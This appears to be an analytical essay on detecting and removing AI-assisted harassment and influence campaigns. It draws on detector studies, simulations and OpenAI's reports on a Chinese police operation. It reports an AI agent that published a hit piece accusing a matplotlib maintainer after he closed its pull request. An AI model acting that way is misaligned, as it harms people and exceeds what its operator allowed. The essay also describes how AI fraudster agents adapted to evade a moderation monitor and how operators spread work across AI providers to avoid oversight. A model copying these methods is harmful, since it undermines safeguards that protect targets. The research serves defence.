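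Each detector scored a channel by the strength of its ties to other channels, so the tests measured how well the detectors found groups. A detector that compared exact wording ranked every copy-and-paste campaign above the ordinary channels. When each channel phrased the message differently, the same detector ranked a campaign channel above an ordinary one 36% to 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. A detector that compared posting times did so 95% to 97% of the time for synchronised campaigns and 42% to 54% of the time for the others.

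Comparing the meaning of posts worked far better. It separated campaign channels from ordinary ones almost perfectly when each channel published four campaign posts a day, even if half the channels posted in Russian and half in English. Campaigns were much harder to find when each channel published one vaguely worded campaign post a day. On average, at most one of the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

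The detector also wrongly flagged more ordinary channels when searching for quiet campaigns. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect, it had to flag 17% of ordinary channels, compared with at most 0.3% for the busier campaigns. The errors mostly affected channels that relay the same sources as each other. The detector wrongly flagged 29% of channels that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of Iran-aligned channels, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels.

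A barrage of abuse is more like the busy campaigns, because it has to deliver many messages to one person in a short time. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test harassment, and their busy channels each published 56 campaign posts over two weeks. The accounts that attacked Vicky Xu sent about three messages each, too few to compare one account with another, so a platform would have to pool all the messages one person receives and look for similar ones.

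Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram, in which a language model ran 100 ordinary channels. Every detector failed, and comparing posts by meaning ranked campaign channels correctly only 57% to 61% of the time. Posts from the simulated channels were so similar that the detector scored the channels as about 40 times as coordinated as real ones, even without a campaign. Simulations that use AI agents as ordinary users may therefore be misleading about how well detection works. Real platforms could develop the same problem as more people write their posts with language models.

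Some ordinary channels in the simulation repeated the campaign's claims, and the detector wrongly flagged many of those channels. A real person who joins an attack after reading posts by AI personas could likewise look like another persona.

None of these tests uses internet addresses, devices or phone numbers, because outside researchers rarely have them. The published error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a platform could detect personas with its own records. Those records should remain useful for detection longer than repeated wording does, because an operator would have to pay for a separate phone number and connection for every persona.

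### The missing experiment

To test whether takedowns work against an operator who creates new accounts, researchers would have to remove accounts repeatedly, let the operator replace them, and count the messages that reach a target. No published simulation or experiment seems to do all three.

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing repeated removal. In its simulated social network, ten AI agents tried to defraud 100 others while a language model monitored public posts and banned suspicious accounts. When the model DeepSeek-V3 ran the fraudsters, the bans cut the share of users who lost money from 15% to 3%. The monitor caught about 75% of the fraudsters and banned no innocent users.

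In a further test, Ren and colleagues banned a fifth of the fraudsters in each of five rounds and showed the survivors what the banned accounts had posted. The survivors adapted, and the share of fraudsters the monitor could detect fell from about 90% to 75%. But the researchers didn't replace the banned agents, so the group shrank with every round. The results also depend heavily on the simulated victims. In a run without bans, the share of ordinary users who lost money fell from 11% to 1% when a stronger model played them.

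Replacement could reverse the result. Suppose an operator has 100 accounts that each send a target three messages a day, and the platform removes a fixed share of them every evening:

| Over five days | Platform removes 75% | Platform removes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received if nobody replaces the accounts | about 400 | about 333 |
| Messages received if the operator replaces them overnight | 1,500 | 1,500 |
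| Replacement accounts needed | 300 | 360 |

If removed accounts are replaced, better detection forces the operator to obtain 60 more accounts but does not reduce the number of messages the target receives. That number would fall only if the platform removed accounts earlier in the day or the operator ran out of money.

One experiment with human participants did give the operators spare accounts. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses five days of activity by 86 people on a purpose-built social network. Four campaigns promoted positions on matters such as healthcare and a wealth tax. Each began with five bots and had 15 in reserve to activate after suspensions. The bots' software had been trained to balance influence against the risk of suspension.

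La Gatta and colleagues examine how well people and software recognise the bots, not how much the suspensions reduced the campaigns' reach. They find that combining participants' reports with software predictions works better than using either alone. This is encouraging for harassment cases, where the target has a strong reason to report the accounts, although the campaigns in the experiment had no individual target.

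Other simulations cover separate parts of the problem. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), most of the toxic content that bans prevented would have come from the banned agents themselves. An operator could use new accounts to post that content anyway. *Attention* (2026) does include a victim, but studies bystanders. One AI agent publishes another's personal details, and the researchers observe whether young adults speak up.

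Researchers already have much of the software they would need to simulate AI-run harassment campaigns. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and compares each with a matched run without the operators. Schroeder and colleagues propose using such simulations to compare centrally controlled accounts, adaptive swarms, and mixed teams of people and AI. They also recommend studying how a campaign divides its work after a platform intervenes. Both groups are mainly concerned with public opinion, but a similar design could measure harassment.

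The operator in such an experiment would have a fixed budget and could buy new accounts at market prices after each takedown. Researchers could vary how quickly they remove accounts and whether they suspend them one by one or the whole network at once. They could also test limits on replies from new accounts. A run without takedowns would be the baseline, and a run with paid human writers would show how much difference automation makes.

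In each run, researchers would count the hostile messages delivered to the target and the genuine users wrongly removed. They would also record how long the operator took to return and how much it spent. They would add up the output of all the operator's accounts, including replacements.

The target could be an unused account that only counts messages, so nobody would have to read the abuse. Ordinary users would be harder to represent. The failure of the simulated Telegram suggests using real people's posts as background, because detectors would otherwise be tested against an unrealistically uniform crowd. Researchers would also need real cases to learn how long harassers persist, since a simulated operator stops only when its budget or instructions run out.

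## Documented harassment with AI, and what takedowns did to it

The fullest public record of harassment with AI comes from the chats of one ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user repeatedly asked the chatbot to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. OpenAI banned the account and in February 2026 described its findings.

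The status reports are valuable because they show an operation from the inside, including some of its failures. But whoever wrote them presumably wanted to impress their superiors, so it matters which claims OpenAI could check.

### The Chinese police operation

The user claimed that 300 people in their province worked on these operations and that other provinces had similar teams. The teams ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The status reports mentioned over 100 tactics, such as flooding critics' conversations with irrelevant posts, stirring up quarrels among dissidents and pressuring their families.

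AI seems to have had a supporting role. According to the user, the teams used it to monitor and profile targets, translate, write posts and do paperwork. The user said teams in their province had tried three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, but the attacks it found online did not appear to come from its own models.

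The operation needed 300 people in one province. It is therefore evidence about a large human workforce with some help from AI, and only indirectly about automated harassment by one person running a swarm.

OpenAI searched the internet for traces of what the user had described:

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Staff launched a hashtag against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | A small number of posts with that hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot |
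| They spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with photos of a gravestone | A 2023 news report about the hoax, and an X account posing as his funeral committee |
| They ran a website with personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same unusual name, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 |
| They impersonated dissidents on Bluesky before the real people could join | Five accounts in the name of the dissident Hui Bo, all created on one day |
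| They used over 50 fake accounts to abuse a pro-Taiwan account on X and sent it terrorist images | No match |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No way to check |

The hashtag is the strongest match, because hardly anyone used it and the user probably needed inside knowledge to name it. The death hoax is weaker evidence, since anyone who had read about it could have claimed credit. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operatives who took credit for other people's work in their own internal reports.

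One X account connected two of the campaigns. In January 2025 it sent nine replies to a single post by Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, insulting him and a human rights group. It then posted nothing until 19 November, when it published six tweets against Takaichi. The account survived for at least ten months but sent only 15 messages. An account that stays silent between attacks gives a platform little to notice, so it can survive for a long time even if it sends few messages over its lifetime.

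### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and would soon become Japan's prime minister. The draft plan included hostile comments, accusations of far-right sympathies, and emails to Japanese politicians from people pretending to be foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead largely as planned.

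That report said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The user had little reason to invent a failure, but the removals would also have been a convenient excuse for poor results. OpenAI does not say how many accounts the campaign had, so the platforms may have removed nearly all of them or only a small share.

The campaign continued in some form. In November, accounts began using a new version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese, with the same images. The accounts had almost no audience. By the end of the month, no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically received no likes or replies, and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views.

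The takedowns may not explain this, because the posts OpenAI examined were the ones that platforms had missed, and they failed too. New accounts with no followers and clumsy Japanese might have been ignored even if nobody had removed any of them. But platforms may have found the busiest accounts first and left the ones least likely to succeed.

The user also recorded that their unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these, or less than 0.3%, had drawn over 300 shares or comments, though most posts by real people never reach that number either. The figure shows that the unit rarely produced anything popular, but not how many people saw an ordinary post or how many of the posts appeared in a target's notifications.

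Dissidents are more exposed to a few hundred hostile accounts than a prime minister with a staff, who can easily ignore them. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI could not verify this, and the three dissident or pro-Taiwan accounts on X whose status it reported were all still active on 30 November 2025.

If some dissidents did fall silent, online abuse may not have been the only reason. The user's reports stressed the value of combining online abuse with offline pressure. In one case, plain-clothes officers reportedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if someone else had put them up. Suspending every X account that shared those pictures would not necessarily make the relatives safer.

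### Turning enforcement against the victims

The operation also tried to have platforms punish its targets. The user described how this worked against Hui Bo on X:

1. Fake accounts posted abusive replies to his tweets.
2. They provoked him into arguing back.
3. Operators filed thousands of reports accusing his answers of breaking X's rules.
4. X's automated systems restricted his account.

OpenAI confirmed that X was restricting Hui's account on 29 November 2025, with a warning that visitors had to click through, but could not establish that anyone had sent the reports or that they had caused the restriction. The method is still plausible, because a moderator or program reviewing only Hui's angry reply would miss the fake accounts that had been goading him.

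The user claimed to have supported some false reports with AI-generated screenshots. A security official also said that operators had forged documents from an American county court and sent them to a social media company to get something removed. According to the official, the operators didn't finish that attempt but thought it had potential.

Impersonation made Hui harder to find. The user claimed that operators had created dozens of copies of Hui's X account. When OpenAI searched for his name, it found accounts with his name and picture but not the real one, even though the real one had a verification badge and about 11,000 followers. Some of the copies displayed an email address and a phone number that he had not published on his own profile, perhaps to encourage strangers to contact him.

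The fake accounts on Bluesky could also get a dissident's real account removed. If five accounts already use the dissident's name when the real person joins, the genuine account is the newest and has the fewest followers, so a platform that automatically removed the latest copy would remove the genuine one.

False reports are also well suited to automation. An operator can buy phone verification codes for 1,000 accounts for about $260 at the American price and have a language model describe the supposed offence differently in each report. The accounts don't need to post anything, so detectors that look for similar posts would not find them. Reusing the accounts against other targets would lower the cost per target.

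A rule that suspends people faster, or after fewer complaints, would therefore help both harassers and victims who file reports. Platforms can reduce the problem by looking at the whole exchange, giving less weight to new accounts that only file complaints, and ignoring the number of reports when deciding whether a post breaks the rules. This takes time, but a platform could hide hostile replies from the target's notifications while it investigates.

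### Bans by AI companies

ChatGPT's refusal delayed the Takaichi campaign by about two weeks at most. The police staff said they already had other models, and people can carry out most of the plan without AI. When OpenAI banned the user, the operation lost the tool that one person preferred for editing its paperwork.

Models are also inconsistent in what they refuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group asked for short comments insulting Teacher Li, and the models refused to write personal attacks on him. The other group generated batches of comments that OpenAI says were meant partly to harass Chinese dissidents. Models may be more likely to refuse requests that sound insulting, and a harasser can do a lot of harm with text that looks like ordinary criticism.

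Some operators return after a ban or divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a probably Russian operation returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. No company sees all of such an operation, and none sees any part that runs on downloaded models.

A ban also leaves everything outside the AI company's service in place. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* announced a ban on accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. About a week later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reported that the institute's website listed at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

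The information an AI company holds may be more useful than the ban. A social network can see accounts but often cannot tell who writes for them, while an AI company can see one user asking for text that later appears under several names. That could partly make up for the loss of repeated wording in the posts. OpenAI and the platforms already exchange some leads. OpenAI's investigation of a Russian operation in Africa began with a lead from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook pages.

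Sharing leads has little effect on a careful operator who writes everything with a local model. How much it helps also depends on how long the AI company watches before it acts. An immediate ban stops the company's model from contributing to the campaign, but it may also leave the company unable to monitor the accounts involved.

### Follower counts and borrowed audiences

OpenAI's February report includes a rare comparison of similar AI-written posts from different accounts. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their views ranged from 57, for a tweet from an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, for one from an account with over 600,000 followers.

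OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than AI authorship. Six tweets are a small sample, and large accounts may have other advantages, such as being favoured by X's recommendation system. But the same model wrote all the tweets from the same prompt, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600-fold.

This supports the earlier evidence that removing an established account can greatly reduce reach. But the large accounts may be harder to remove. OpenAI could not tell how the text got from ChatGPT to the six accounts, which also published other material. If a real person with 600,000 followers agreed to post the text, a rule against fake accounts might not apply.

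An operator without followers can reach a publication's audience by placing articles in it. The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operation's batches of social media comments received few likes, views or replies.

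Most of that material concerned the war between the United States and Iran, but the method would also work for a false accusation against an individual. A social network could remove posts linking to an article that made the accusation, but the article would stay up until an editor took it down. According to NPR, one outlet, Middle East Monitor, deleted its fake authors' pages after OpenAI's report. Posts by another fake author were still up in the community section of the American site Daily Kos.

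The Rybar tweet got only 57 views, but if it had been an insult in reply to Hui Bo, it could still have harmed him, because one of those views could have been his.

### Planning for removal

OpenAI's June report shows how one group prepared for takedowns. The group's members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. In internal reports, they recommended giving Facebook accounts believable everyday personalities, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so Facebook would not connect them. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

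The backup accounts may have months of harmless posts by the time the operator needs them. That history makes them harder to recognise but also harder to replace, so a platform would do much more damage to the operation if it found and removed them along with the active accounts.

The June report does not show whether these preparations worked. OpenAI linked a set of X accounts to the other group. These accounts had few or no followers and had posted only a few times when they took part in a campaign against the company. X suspended them without waiting for OpenAI's findings. OpenAI placed the whole activity in the lowest of six categories for how far influence operations spread, because it stayed on one platform and nobody outside the network seemed to pick it up.

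Operations that come back also don't always find an audience. OpenAI (2025) revisited an operation it had first described in October 2024 and found that the operation's YouTube and TikTok channels, which featured an AI newsreader, had only about 1,900 followers each. Views varied widely between videos, with 63,300 for one and 87 for another.

Harassment can also continue after one network is completely removed if a government has commissioned it from several offices and companies. An account linked to the police campaign insulted Teacher Li in January 2025, and the apparent contractors behind one group of banned ChatGPT accounts tried to insult him later. The account and the contractors may have had no connection except a similar client.

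Operators can also write text that breaks no rule. In Argentina, a for-hire operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, whom the authorities had arrested and the press described as a Russian cult leader. Its fake accounts commented on Rolling Stone Argentina's music posts to complain about an article the magazine had published on him. According to OpenAI, some of the operators' prompts asked for text that complied with Meta's guidelines. A moderator who judged each comment separately would have had little reason to remove it.

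### A single agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python charting tool. According to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and he had set that task aside for beginners. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

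The post was about 1,100 words long. In a follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew the article.

It is unclear how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh examined its record on GitHub, the site where it submitted code, and found that it had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack eight hours in. The agent's anonymous operator later told Shambaugh that they had given it only brief instructions, such as to reply to people without asking first, and had not seen the post before it went up. The operator also shared a personality file, which contained instructions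 to hold strong opinions and not back down.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Nobody has verified the operator's account. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that some of the coverage had been too credulous.

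Whichever explanation is right, a single account did the damage with one post, and it made no secret of being an AI. There was no network to remove, and methods that look for similar accounts would have had nothing to compare it with. GitHub could easily have deleted the account, since the agent's code, comments and blog all went through its service, but people were already discussing the accusations elsewhere.

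Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account then became inactive. A takedown can destroy evidence that an accusation came from a machine, which the accused person may need to defend their reputation. Without deleting the account, GitHub could have stopped the agent from posting and added a warning to what it had written.

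The agent ran for six days after publishing the attack, but it later posted an apology and attacked nobody else. Only the operator had both the ability to stop it everywhere and a clear responsibility to do so. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and operators liable for them. Such rules would probably be easier to enforce against a careless hobbyist than against a police force on another continent.

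### Undetected campaigns and missing comparisons

OpenAI can investigate only people who use its services. It learned about the police operation because one person asked ChatGPT to improve some paperwork. A colleague who used Qwen on an office computer would have left OpenAI no record to find. The documented cases therefore overrepresent operators who are careless or who prefer American chatbots. The poor results in these cases may not be typical, because a campaign that looked like a genuine crowd could have done better and escaped notice.

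The companies' reports also overrepresent governments, since companies that investigate influence operations have less reason to write about a private grudge. A reader who commented on Shambaugh's blog said they had to delete a social media page after a stalker directed about 300 bots at it, programmed with the reader's personal information. The reader also said that the police were not equipped to deal with it and the websites did not care. Nobody has verified the story, and the reader did not say whether a language model wrote the abuse. If the story is accurate, it is closer to one person running hundreds of personas than anything in OpenAI's reports.

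Even a well-documented takedown is hard to assess without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The Argentine operation told its workers to post 20 times a day from each fake account. If the roughly 200 accounts that platforms removed from the Takaichi campaign had posted at that rate, removing them would have prevented up to 4,000 posts aday, provided the operators did not replace them. If the operators had replacements ready the next morning, the removals would have prevented very little. The police status report, as OpenAI describes it, is compatible with either outcome.
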